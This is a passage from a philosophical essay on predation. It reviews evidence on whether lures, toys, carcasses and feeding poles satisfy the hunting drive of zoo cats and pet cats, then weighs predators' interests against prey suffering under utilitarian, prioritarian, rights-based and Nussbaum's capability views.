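Nussbaum's answer depends on the testable claim that an animal with a good substitute no longer misses real prey very much. The Bronx Zoo's contented tiger is weak evidence for this, and other zoos give similar accounts. In Live Science's *Zoos Fake Hunts to Satisfy Predators' Killer Instincts*, one zoo describes lions and tigers that stalk, chase and pounce on "boomer balls". Auckland Zoo's *Enriching play a win for big cats* describes tigers that capture and drag weighted buoys. Big cats evidently treat some heavy objects rather like prey, but these accounts don't show how the cats would respond to a live deer.

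If a substitute satisfies the drive to hunt, the animal should show less distress, such as pacing, keep using the substitute after the novelty wears off, and make less effort to find live prey when it has the chance. The last sign matters most, because an animal can enjoy a ball and still want to hunt. It is also the hardest to observe in a zoo, where researchers usually record how active the animals are. Faunalytics' *Environmental Enrichment Improves Zoo Carnivores’ Positive Behaviors* summarises an analysis of many carnivore species that used activity, play and engagement with the surroundings as signs of good welfare, but a tiger could show all of these and still want to hunt deer.

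### Toys and better food for cats

Pet cats that go outdoors can hunt whenever they like, so they offer the best test. In *Provision of High Meat Content Food and Object Play Reduce Predation*, Cecchetti, Crowley and colleagues (2021) recruited 219 households in south-west England, with 355 cats, where cats had recently brought in prey. Owners recorded what their cats brought home for seven weeks, took a week to introduce a change, and then kept records for another five weeks. Some owners switched their cats to a grain-free food whose protein came mainly from meat. Others played with their cats for five to ten minutes a day, and others put the cats' dry food in a puzzle feeder, a ball that the cat has to work at to get the food out. A control group changed nothing.

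Compared with the control group, cats on the meat-rich food brought home 36% fewer animals and cats whose owners played with them brought home 25% fewer. Cats with puzzle feeders brought home 33% more.

A cat may kill less without wanting to hunt less. Another group of cats in the trial wore brightly coloured collar covers and brought home 42% fewer birds, presumably because the birds saw them coming. Play doesn't warn prey, and ten minutes of it a day hardly reduces the time a cat has for hunting, so it most likely weakened the urge to hunt, at least a little.

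The owners' games imitated a hunt quite closely. Owners pulled a toy on a line slowly away from the cat, which could stalk or ambush it, and then gave the cat a toy mouse filled with bubble wrap to catch, bite and kick. The cats brought home 35% fewer mammals, but play had no discernible effect on the number of birds they brought home. Most cats took to the toys, some asked for more, and 29 of the 38 owners who answered a survey planned to continue the games.

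The food's effect suggests that well-fed cats do some of their hunting for nutrition. If so, that hunting doesn't reflect an interest in hunting itself. Cecchetti and colleagues couldn't tell which ingredient made the difference, but they think it may have been a particular amino acid or micronutrient, which manufacturers might be able to add without using more meat.

A substitute can resemble hunting without satisfying the drive to hunt. A puzzle feeder makes a cat work for its food, as hunting does, yet the cats that used one hunted more. They may have been hungry or frustrated because they couldn't get the food out easily, and some owners said their cats lost interest in the feeder. Better training might have helped.

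The trial provides only limited evidence about play. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 40%. Owners knew which treatment their cats were getting, and they could count only the prey that reached the house. In two small studies that used collar cameras, cats brought home 9 of 39 catches and 11 of 62. Play might therefore have changed where cats left their prey, though Cecchetti and colleagues think a real fall in hunting is more likely. The 65 cats in the play group also still brought home 202 animals in five weeks, about three each, so play had not stopped them wanting to hunt.

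By contrast, *What the Cat Dragged in*, a study of pet cats in the UK, cites work by Panchana and others that linked play to more predation. It suggests that play may relieve the desire to hunt in some cats but sharpen the skills of others. An average reduction of 25% is compatible with this, since a few cats could still have hunted more.

### One drive for toys and prey

Hunger makes cats both hunt more and play more, which suggests that the same motivation lies behind both. Experiments on mice support this. In *Medial preoptic circuit induces hunting-like actions to target objects and prey* (2018), Park, Jeong and colleagues used light to stimulate a pathway from the medial preoptic area, near the base of the brain, to the midbrain. The mice vigorously engaged with objects and chased moving ones. When they met a cricket during stimulation, they hunted it down and bit it to death. According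 to Medical Xpress' *Animal cyborg* (2018), some cells in the medial preoptic area are also active when unstimulated mice play with toys.

This helps Nussbaum, because it means a drive involved in hunting can be directed at something that was never alive. But an animal can chase an object without satisfying the drive. Daesoo Kim, who led the research, said the mice "anxiously chased" their targets and called the urge a craving. The mice couldn't have satisfied it in the ordinary way, since the researchers controlled when it started and stopped. To find out whether toys can replace prey, someone would have to let unstimulated mice chase objects for a while and then see whether they left a cricket alone.

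### Moving lures

Williams, Waran and colleagues (1996), in *The effect of a moving bait on the behaviour of captive cheetahs*, came close to doing this by accident. They hung a dead rabbit from a pulley that ran down 34 metres of sloping wire at Edinburgh Zoo. The zoo's two cheetahs, both born in captivity, needed two weeks of training before they would chase it, but then chased it every time. They crouched near the spot where the rabbit came in, typically gave it a ten-metre start, sprinted after it and knocked it off the wire with a forepaw. They sprinted three times as often as they had when keepers handed them a rabbit.

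The cheetahs also spent more time watching their surroundings, even after the device was removed. Almost all the extra watching was directed at the hoofed animals in neighbouring enclosures. Williams and colleagues count this watching as part of hunting, and conclude that the device gave the cheetahs an outlet and improved their welfare. They may be right about welfare, because an alert cheetah is probably better off than a bored one. But if chasing the rabbit had satisfied the drive to hunt, the cheetahs should have taken less interest in their neighbours. The lure seems to have made them more interested in live prey. The study had only two cheetahs and no comparison group, so this is only a reason to doubt that the lure satisfied the drive.

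In an earlier attempt, a zoo gave a puma a "mechanical hare" that the puma could summon, but abandoned the device when the puma hunted more often than wild pumas do. The puma clearly wasn't bored, but it may have kept chasing the hare either because it enjoyed the chase or because catching the hare never quite satisfied the urge to hunt.

Many zoos now let cheetahs chase a lure. *The Effect of Exercise on Behavioral and Physiologic Measures of Stress* compared four cheetahs that ran with ten that didn't. The runners moved about more at other times without pacing, and the stress hormones in their droppings fell between the first and second halves of the summer. A fall in four animals might have other causes, such as the weather. *Development of an evidence-based welfare approach for cheetahs* also reports that cheetah runs affected behaviour, but found no group differences in hair cortisol.

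### Live fish, bones and carcasses

Live prey isn't a substitute, because the prey is a victim, but it is a useful comparison. If a lure or a bone did a predator as much good as a live fish, it would replace most of what the fish provided.

Shepherdson, Carlstead and colleagues (1993), in *The influence of food presentation on the behavior of small cats*, gave live fish to a fishing cat, a wild species from Asia. The cat slept 60% less and began to hunt in ways they had not seen before. The effects lasted at least two days and perhaps as long as eight. So a cat living quietly on prepared food either still had the urge to hunt or quickly acquired it.

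Bashaw, Bloomsmith and colleagues (2003) made the nearest thing to a direct comparison for large cats in *To hunt or not to hunt?*. They gave five lions and tigers horse leg bones twice a week for four weeks, and put live fish in shallow pools twice a week for another four. On fish days, two Sumatran tigers performed stereotypies such as pacing in 30% of observations, down from 60%, and the improvement lasted for two more days. Conservation Evidence's *Carnivores* (2018), a digest of published trials, lists the same experiment as finding no significant difference. Both reports could be accurate, because with only two tigers, even a halving may not be statistically significant.

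Bones also reduced stereotypies, from 28% of observations to 17% across the lions and tigers. A bone can't flee or die, so the animals must have benefited from something other than catching prey, perhaps from having something to gnaw. The figures for fish and bones cover different groups of animals, so we can't use them to tell which helped more.

A whole carcass gives a predator more to do than minced meat. *Intact carcasses as enrichment for large felids* (McPhee, 2002) found that leopards, snow leopards and lions in three American zoos performed fewer stereotypies (repetitive behaviours such as pacing) when they got large carcasses. Two trials from 2026 are less encouraging. One of them, *Feasts and fasts* (Brunner, Burkevica and colleagues, 2026), filmed three jaguars in Sweden for eight weeks. On feeding days the jaguars spent 88 minutes foraging when they got a whole sheep or goat,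 and 12 minutes when they got a plucked and skinned chicken. Their pacing hardly changed, but they paced for only about 15 minutes a day on average, so there was little pacing to reduce.

Hryhorenko, Demoulin and colleagues, in *Effects of implementing a whole-carcass feeding routine on the behaviour*, expected three male lions in Australia to pace less after switching to whole carcasses. Every nine days the lions received about 200 kilograms of kangaroo and goat, which they could eat for two or three days before a long fast. By the second month they were pacing more than before the change, and they paced most towards the end of each fast, probably because they were waiting for food. The park also changed which enclosures the lions used and when, so the trial is weak evidence about the effect of carcasses themselves. It does show that copying one feature of life in the wild, in this case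 the long gap between meals, can make things worse if the animal can do nothing to end the gap.

Keepers can also make a cat work for its meat. Conservation Evidence describes a trial in which two cougars and two tigers pulled deer meat from a bungee cord. The cougars' pacing fell from 32% of observations to 6%, while the tigers' rose from 4% to 8.5%. The tigers paced more the first time and less the second, so the unfamiliar object may have unsettled them.

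Feeding poles, which make tigers climb three to six metres for their food, have a longer record. In *Twenty years of the tiger feeding pole*, Law and Kitchener surveyed 19 mostly British zoos and found that 79% had used the poles, usually about once a week. They also compared skeletons, and tigers that had used poles scored four times lower for arthrosis, a wearing of the joints. That is good evidence of a health benefit, though zoos that put up poles may also look after their tigers better in other ways. We can't tell from it whether climbing for meat feels anything like hunting.

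### Which parts of a hunt each substitute replaces

*A comparative study of the speeds*, a paper on cheetahs chasing lures, notes that zoos still have difficulty providing fully for stalking, chasing and killing. The table gives a rough judgement of what each substitute exercises and includes live fish for comparison.

| | Search | Stalk | Chase | Seize | Kill | Eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
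| Heavy ball or buoy | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Play with an owner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Puzzle feeder | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bait on a wire | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pole or bungee | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whole carcass | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Live fish | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the substitutes lets the animal make a kill, though a cat can bite and kick its toy mouse. They also do very little to replace the search for prey, and Bandeli and colleagues' findings on itinerant species suggest that this may be the more serious gap.

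Searching is also the easiest part of hunting to provide without a victim. A keeper can hide food over a large area or lay a scent trail, as the Swedish zoo did with blood for its jaguars. Animals also explore things unrelated to prey. In *A Comparison of Food and Non-Food Enrichment with Zoo-Housed African Lions* (2025), twelve lions explored more when they found ice blocks, eggs, mirrors or lavender in their enclosures, though their stereotypies did not clearly change. Each item was there for only a day, so the lions had no time to tire of it.

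### Boredom and the missing comparison

Animals tire of toys. Cecchetti and colleagues limited play to ten minutes because adult cats lose interest after that. They attribute this to *habituation*, in which an animal responds less to something as it gets used to it. A cat that has grown used to a toy may still want to hunt, but one that has had enough hunting would ignore a mouse too. An owner can get some idea of which has happened by offering a different toy.

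Real prey is less likely to become boring because it does something different each time. Most trials of substitutes were too short to show whether lures and toys hold an animal's interest as long. Williams and colleagues observed their cheetahs with the device for ten days, and the cats in the English trial played for five weeks. Feeding poles have stayed in use for decades, but they come with food, so tigers have a reason to keep climbing even if the climb has become dull.

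Most of the zoo trials also involved fewer than six animals, so one restless tiger can change the average. Zoos may be more willing to report a device that worked than one the animals ignored.

Even a large, long trial of this kind would leave out the most important comparison, between the zoo animal and a well-fed one that is free to hunt. Researchers need that comparison to measure the unmet interest in hunting. The zoo trials instead compare an animal that has a lure with the same animal, or a similar one, without it. If the lure helps, researchers learn only that it is better than an ordinary day in the enclosure, which may be a low standard. The English cats were free to hunt, but the researchers counted their prey and did not measure how contented the cats were.

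### Robotic and simulated prey

This is conjecture, but a much more capable intervener, such as a very advanced AI, might fill the gaps in the table with a better version of the robots that Bruers and colleagues propose. Such a robot could leave a scent trail for several miles, hide, detect the predator and flee in a way that suited the terrain. It could struggle when caught and go limp after a bite to the throat. The predator would then get every part of the hunt, including something it would presumably take for a kill.

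Such prey could also change its behaviour often enough that the predator doesn't get used to it. It should sometimes escape, since wild lions succeed in only about 40% of their hunts. The puma's mechanical hare suggests that a predator shouldn't be able to summon prey whenever it likes. Designers could instead adjust how often the prey appears by watching whether the predator rests after a hunt or goes straight back to searching.

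The cheetahs at Edinburgh suggest that realistic robots could sharpen a tiger's interest in live animals, making it more dangerous to gazelles and more frustrated behind a fence. To avoid this, the robots would have to be at least as attractive as the gazelles, or the gazelles would have to be out of sight. A predator might also learn to tell robots from gazelles by smell, as cats learn which of their toys contain food.

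An AI could instead simulate the hunt in the predator's brain, without a robot, but it would be harder to tell from outside whether the predator was satisfied. Park's experiment showed that stimulation can make mice pursue vigorously, but a tiger that spent its days chasing things that weren't there might be enjoying itself or might be driven by a craving. The AI would need a way to measure pleasure separately from desire before it could call the tiger satisfied.

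### What remains for a cat, a tiger and a wolf

A pet cat probably loses least when substitutes replace hunting. Its owner can offer most of the hunting sequence in a few minutes a day, and the English trial suggests that this reduces the urge to hunt as well as keeping the cat occupied. Some of the urge remains, since the cats in the trial kept killing. An indoor cat has no chance to kill, so its owner would have to look for restlessness or distress as signs of an unmet urge. Meat-rich food, several short games and a change of toys might satisfy most of the urge, though a cat that used to hunt outdoors may miss hunting more than one that never has.

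For a zoo tiger the answer is much less certain. Poles, bones and carcasses exercise its strength and sometimes reduce its pacing, but these trials don't show that it stops wanting live prey. Keepers could also give tigers more chances to search and stalk than most seem to now. Kleinlugtenbelt (2023), in *Large carnivore feeding in European zoos*, found that the zoos visited for a survey rarely fed large carcasses and used no pulley feeders. Zoos might therefore be able to satisfy much of a tiger's unmet interest in hunting with methods they haven't tried. We don't know whether a tiger that had a good chase and a meal would still lack something because it hadn't killed anything.

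If people fenced a wild wolf off from its prey with only present methods to replace hunting, nearly all of its interest in hunting would go unmet, however large that interest is. None of these trials involved wolves, and a carcass left by a fence replaces only the last part of a hunt. The pack would no longer need to travel, pick out a vulnerable elk or work together to bring it down. A convincing robot elk with a large territory to run in might restore most of that, but nobody has tested one on a pack.

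## How the verdict depends on the rule for weighing

In a passage that McMahan quotes, the nineteenth-century pessimist Arthur Schopenhauer suggests that anyone who thinks the world contains more pleasure than pain can quickly test this by comparing the feelings of an animal devouring another with those of its victim. Few people who try this will think the predator's pleasure comes close to the victim's pain.

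But the test compares only two animals during one meal. It leaves out the rest of the life the victim loses, the fright of other animals that escape, and the predator's later kills, perhaps dozens a year. It also leaves out that the victim would eventually have died of something else, and that death might have been worse. And while a kill is over in minutes, a lion that can't hunt might be restless every day of the year, which the test doesn't count either.

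### A sum for one predator

A simple formula can include all of this. It is only an illustration, and none of the philosophers discussed here uses it. It compares letting a well-fed predator hunt with stopping it and giving it the best available substitute:

Stop the hunting if **N × (S + D − C) > H − R**.

- **H** is what a year of hunting is worth to the predator, apart from the food.
- **R** is what a year with the best substitute is worth to it, so H − R is its unmet hunting interest.
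- **N** is the number of animals it kills in a year.
- **S** is the suffering of an average victim during the kill.
- **D** is the value of the good life that the victim loses.
- **C** is the suffering and lost life that another death would have brought instead.

Let the common unit for these quantities be the harm an animal suffers in one minute of a painful kill. Nobody can measure this harm precisely, but the unit helps show how large the predator's loss would have to be.

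For lions, N is probably no more than about 50. *Food ecology of the Kalahari Lion Panthera leo vernayi* (Eloff, 1984) estimates that a Kalahari lion makes perhaps 50 kills a year, considerably more than lions elsewhere in Africa, because it catches so many porcupines and other small or young mammals. *Resolving a conservation dilemma* (O’Brien, Kinnaird and colleagues, 2018) reports 768 kills in 4,756 lion-days for 21 lionesses tracked with satellite collars in Kenya, or about 59 a year for each lioness. That figure overstates how many animals one lion kills, since lionesses share kills and sometimes take carcasses from hyenas. Wild lions hunt because they are hungry, so a fed lion might kill far fewer than 50.

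Many kills take less than the quarter of an hour that McMahan mentions, so setting S at 15 favors the prey. If only suffering counts, and we set C at zero for now, the lion's victims suffer 50 × 15 = 750 units a year, or about two a day.

Captive polar bears pace for about a quarter of the day. If a fenced lion were restless for as long, each minute of restlessness would need to be only 1/175 as bad as a minute of painful dying for the balance to favour letting it hunt. Schopenhauer's test makes the predator's interest look negligible because it compares intensity and ignores duration.

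Fear may add little to the total. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which lions succeeded in 10% to 28% of their attempts, so 50 kills would mean up to 450 failures. If each failure caused one animal a minute of fear a tenth as bad as dying, the total would rise by only 45 units. It would rise much more if prey lived in constant dread, but the biologist Adam Wilkins doubts that they do. He says in the exchange with Link and Nussbaum that wild animals go about their business peacefully most of the time, and that perpetual stress would kill them.

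### Adding the lives that prey lose

Counting lost life changes the result much more. *Wild Ungulate Prey Size and Feeding Group Demographic Structure Affect Interactions* (2025) found that 57% of the animals lions killed in one part of Tanzania were adults and 41% were yearlings. Many of them might have lived for years. Suppose each victim loses only one good year, and a good day exactly offsets one minute of dying. D is then 365, and the total is 50 × (15 + 365) = 19,000 units a year, or 52 a day. To match that, a lion restless for six hours a day would have to find each of those minutes about a seventh as bad as a minute of painful dying, which is hard to believe of a fed lion with a good lure.

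The value of a good day is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. If a day is worth ten minutes of dying, the lion would have to lose the equivalent of more than eight hours of dying every day. If most prey have lives with more bad than good, as Horta thinks, D is zero or negative, and the required loss falls to two units a day or less.

McMahan would put the figure somewhere between these extremes. He thinks saving a life provides a benefit, so we have less reason to do it than to prevent suffering. If we count lost life at a tenth of its value, the lion's threshold falls from 52 units a day to seven. The same discount should apply to any pleasure the lion misses out on, but not to its frustration.

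Cats provide better evidence about N, because pet cats hunt even though people feed them. The 553 British cats in *What the Cat Dragged in* brought home an average of 18 animals a year. Earlier studies it cites found that cats bring home between 8.8% and 50% of what they catch, so the average number caught could be anywhere from 36 to about 205 a year. *Personality Matters* (2026) used video to record 31 catches by 13 cats in ten days, which would come to about 87 a year for each cat, though some may have been insects.

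The table uses 90 kills and assumes that a cat's victim suffers for five minutes and loses three good months of life. The five minutes and the three months are guesses, though about a fifth of the mammals that the British cats brought home were still alive, so some victims don't die at once.

| | Lion | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Kills in a year (N) | 50 | 90 |
| Suffering in each kill (S) | 15 | 5 |
| Good life lost in each kill (D) | 365 | 90 |
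| Yearly harm, suffering only | 750 | 450 |
| Yearly harm, with lost life | 19,000 | 8,550 |
| Daily loss to the predator that would tip the balance, suffering only | 2 | 1 |
| The same, with lost life | 52 | 23 |

The verdict for a cat's owner also depends on how many animals the individual cat kills. British cats with a full year of records brought home a median of only five animals. If such a cat kills ten animals a year, letting it hunt would be justified if it would otherwise lose about three units a day, even when the prey's lost life counts. Cally, a cat in rural Scotland, brought home 362 animals in 13 months. Even if she brought home everything she caught, her loss from not hunting would have to be about 87 units a day.

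### How the prey would otherwise die

So far C has been zero, which assumes that an animal that escapes a lion enjoys another year and then dies without suffering. Few wild animals die so easily. Suppose that starvation takes five days and is on average a hundredth as bad, minute for minute, as a painful kill. Starvation then causes 72 units of suffering, nearly five times as much as the lion does.

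| What would happen without the lion | C | S + D − C | Yearly total for 50 kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet death a year later | 0 | 380 | 19,000 |
| A slow death from illness a year later, as bad as starvation | 72 | 308 | 15,400 |
| Starvation a month later | 407 | −27 | −1,350 |

In the last row, C is 72 units of suffering plus 335 lost days. The total is negative, so protecting the prey makes them worse off, and there is no reason to stop the lion even if hunting is worth nothing to it. On these figures, escaping the lion benefits an animal that is going to starve only if it gains at least 57 good days.

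Counting only suffering gives the stranger result that the lion benefits the animals it kills, because the slow death from illness is then also worse than the kill, however many good years come first. This result arises partly because the formula follows the same animals to their deaths and ignores how many others are born. If birth control kept a herd at a constant size and its members lived five times as long, only a fifth as many would die each year. Total suffering would be about the same as with the lions, and it would fall if the animals lived even longer.

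C also varies from place to place. McMahan discusses an island in Lake Superior where inbreeding has reduced the wolves and moose have multiplied. Three ecologists proposed bringing in more wolves to keep the ecosystem healthy, and he complains that they never mentioned what wolves do to moose. But he concedes that without wolves the moose may starve in large numbers, which could be worse than being hunted. He thinks that once people can sterilise moose safely, the main advantage of using wolves instead will be that they are cheaper.

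Lions do not always control the numbers of their prey. Eloff concluded that they seem to play an insignificant part in the Kalahari, so stopping them might not cause a population boom there. But drought or hunger may limit prey numbers instead, and could soon kill many of the animals saved from lions. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues report that a fenced reserve in Kenya introduced lions in 2000 and lost 17% of its plains zebras and 19% of its rarer Grevy's zebras within three years. They caution that fencing or competition for grass may have contributed. An AI that managed both places would need a separate estimate of C for each.

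### Priority for the worst off

Even if the estimates were perfect, someone might object to adding them up. In the sum that counts only suffering, mild restlessness outweighs 50 painful deaths because it lasts so long. Many people would say sparing one animal agony matters more than sparing another a large amount of slight discomfort.

*Prioritarians* include this thought in the sum by giving a harm more weight the worse off its victim is. If harm to a dying zebra counts ten times as much as harm to a fed but restless lion, the bar for suffering alone rises from about two units a day to about 20. Under a stricter rule, the worst-off animal always comes first, so no amount of slight restlessness in any number of lions could outweigh one zebra's agony.

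The verdict depends on whether the rule compares moments or whole lives. At the moment of the kill, the zebra is clearly worse off than any lion behind a fence. But a zebra that grazed contentedly for ten years and then had one terrible quarter of an hour may have had a better life than a lion that paced miserably for fifteen years. Comparing whole lives gives the strongest protection to young prey, which have had very little life. Young animals make up a large share of what cats catch. In *What the Cat Dragged in*, juveniles made up 64% of the mammals and 62% of the birds whose age people could judge.

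Giving priority to the worst off can also favour letting lions hunt. If the animals they would have killed starve instead, those animals may be the worst off of all, and a prioritarian would then have an even stronger reason to leave the lions alone.

### Rights against being killed

A right not to be killed is usually understood to limit what people may do to someone, whatever the total benefit. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give organs to five others. If animals have such rights, an AI may not shoot a lion to save 50 zebras a year, nor may it release a zebra into a lion's enclosure because the lion would enjoy the hunt. On this view the verdict doesn't depend on N or H, so nobody has to estimate them.

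But this right restricts only moral agents, and a lion isn't one. Whether the AI must stop the lion depends on whether the zebra also has a right to protection. Regan and Simmons deny that humans owe prey this protection. If they are wrong, the AI should put up the fence even where the lion loses so much that summing the interests would count against it, as long as fencing the lion in doesn't violate its rights.

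According to OpenGlobalRights' *The right to strive in a changing world*, the wrongful thwarting that Nussbaum counts as injustice can be negligent as well as deliberate. A lion can't be negligent, but perhaps a guardian can, if they could easily have protected a zebra and didn't bother. The easier protection becomes, the harder it is to excuse doing nothing.

If animals have rights, the cause of a death can also matter in a way that it doesn't under C. A zebra that starves in a drought has not had its rights violated. But if an AI removes the lions and then lets the growing herd starve, it shares responsibility for those deaths, so it shouldn't remove the lions unless it is also prepared to control the herd's numbers.

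### Thresholds that forbid trading

Nussbaum rejects adding up gains and losses across animals because she sets a threshold for each animal, and a gain for one can't make up for pushing another below its threshold. On her view, the lion keeps its claim to exercise its nature even against fifty zebras, each of which keeps its claim to life however much the lion enjoys hunting.

Under this rule, the exact size of H − R matters less than whether the substitute brings the lion to its threshold. If it does, the lion might still prefer a real hunt, but justice doesn't require giving it everything it would like. If only a real hunt would bring the lion to its threshold, Nussbaum would call the conflict tragic.

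She explains what this means in her reply to Link, who had asked how to judge an action that helps one species and hurts another, such as spraying tsetse flies. Comparing the costs and benefits answers one question, but she thinks we should also ask whether every available choice involves doing wrong. Agamemnon, in the Greek tragedy, must sacrifice his daughter or lose his whole army. Nussbaum thinks he should choose the lesser harm, but that he still does something terrible, and that even making amends cannot completely remove his guilt. (Spraying the flies is not tragic in her view, because she thinks insects aren't sentient.)

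If a fence leaves a lion below its threshold, someone who simply adds up harms can conclude that the lion is owed nothing more once the total favours the zebras. Nussbaum would say that the fence still wrongs the lion. Whoever put it up would owe the lion amends, such as a larger territory, and should keep looking for a better substitute for hunting even if the total already favours the zebras.

### Changing the conditions

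Nussbaum's more hopeful advice, which comes from the philosopher Hegel, is that when we face a tragic choice, we should do as little harm as we can now and try to create a world in which nobody has to make it again. In Sophocles' play, Antigone can carry out her religious duty to her dead brother only by giving up her life. Hegel observed that the modern liberal state has largely removed such dilemmas by protecting religious observance in law. Nussbaum's own example is animal research, which she hopes scientists will replace with computer simulations and other methods that harm no one.

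In *Let Them Eat Hake?*, Milburn (2025) points out that this method tries to keep what is valuable on both sides of a conflict. He applies it to people who may need animal protein, and suggests they could get it from cultivated meat, animals that are not sentient, or farms that never slaughter. He also quotes Nussbaum's remark that a group can keep the value of a practice that unites it while "removing lethal means". She was writing about human traditions, but the remark also fits a wolf pack that chases a robot elk instead of a live one.

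For a cat, the method might even allow live prey such as crickets, which are on Milburn's list of foods that may come from non-sentient animals. If crickets feel nothing, a cat could stalk, catch and kill them without harming anyone. But if they feel pain, a cat that killed dozens a day would do far more harm than one that occasionally caught a mouse.

Breeding predators without a drive to hunt fits the method less well, because it would end the conflict by giving up one of the two things the method is meant to preserve. The liberal state solved Antigone's problem by letting people honour their dead, without trying to rid them of religion. Still, a tiger born without the drive would not miss hunting, so it would not be in Antigone's position.

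### Does the capabilities view have a rule at all?

The OpenGlobalRights review of *Justice for Animals* argues that Nussbaum has a theory of what is valuable in animals' lives but lacks principles for deciding what to do when valuable things conflict. They can conflict within one life, as with the city cat that Nussbaum would keep indoors, or between lives, as in medical research. The reviewer thinks Nussbaum ends up relying on overall consequences when she discusses research, although she says we should never treat animals merely as means.

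She partly answers this in her account of tragedy, where she tells us to look first for an arrangement that meets both claims. That settles the lion's case if a good lure exists. If no such arrangement exists, she advises inflicting the least possible harm, and she gives the example of one death against the deaths of an entire army. Numbers therefore matter, and to find the least harm, an AI would have to compare a lion's frustration with the deaths of 50 zebras. The thresholds had seemed to make that comparison unnecessary.

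Nussbaum could avoid some of this by comparing how far each animal falls below its thresholds. A fed lion behind a fence may fall short in one or two capabilities, while a dead zebra has none left. This comparison would usually favour the zebra, but not if the lion was about to starve. The principle is reasonable, but it ranks losses across different animals, so it brings back some of the trade-offs she wanted to forbid. The reviewer seems to be right about this.

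### Three options compared

The yearly sum does not include the delay in McMahan's proposal to end the drive in future generations. If the change took a century, each lion and its successors would kill up to 5,000 more animals before the hunting stopped. A lure could spare most of those animals, but only if it worked and people could provide it across the lions' whole range. The table assumes each option is ecologically safe unless it says otherwise.

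| Rule | Leave hunting alone | Provide substitutes and stop the hunting | End the drive in future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up suffering only | Best if prey would otherwise die more painfully, or if predators stay restless despite substitutes | Best if substitutes leave little restlessness and other deaths are no worse | Best if substitutes fail and prey can have easier deaths |
| Add up suffering and lost life | Best if the prey would soon starve or have bad lives ahead | Best if the prey have good lives ahead | Good in the long run, but many more prey die first |
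| Give priority to the worst off | Best if the prey would otherwise suffer even worse | Best if predators with substitutes are better off than the prey they would kill | Best if substitutes leave predators miserable for life |
| Right not to be killed by moral agents | Allowed, because predators are not moral agents | Allowed if confinement respects the predator's rights | Allowed if the method violates no living animal's rights |
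| Right to protection from predators | Wrong if protection is possible | Required if it respects the predator's rights | Not enough alone, because present prey stay unprotected |
| Capability thresholds | Leaves prey below their threshold, so acceptable only until a safe alternative exists | Resolves the conflict if the predator reaches its threshold | Resolves it for later animals if they can flourish without hunting |
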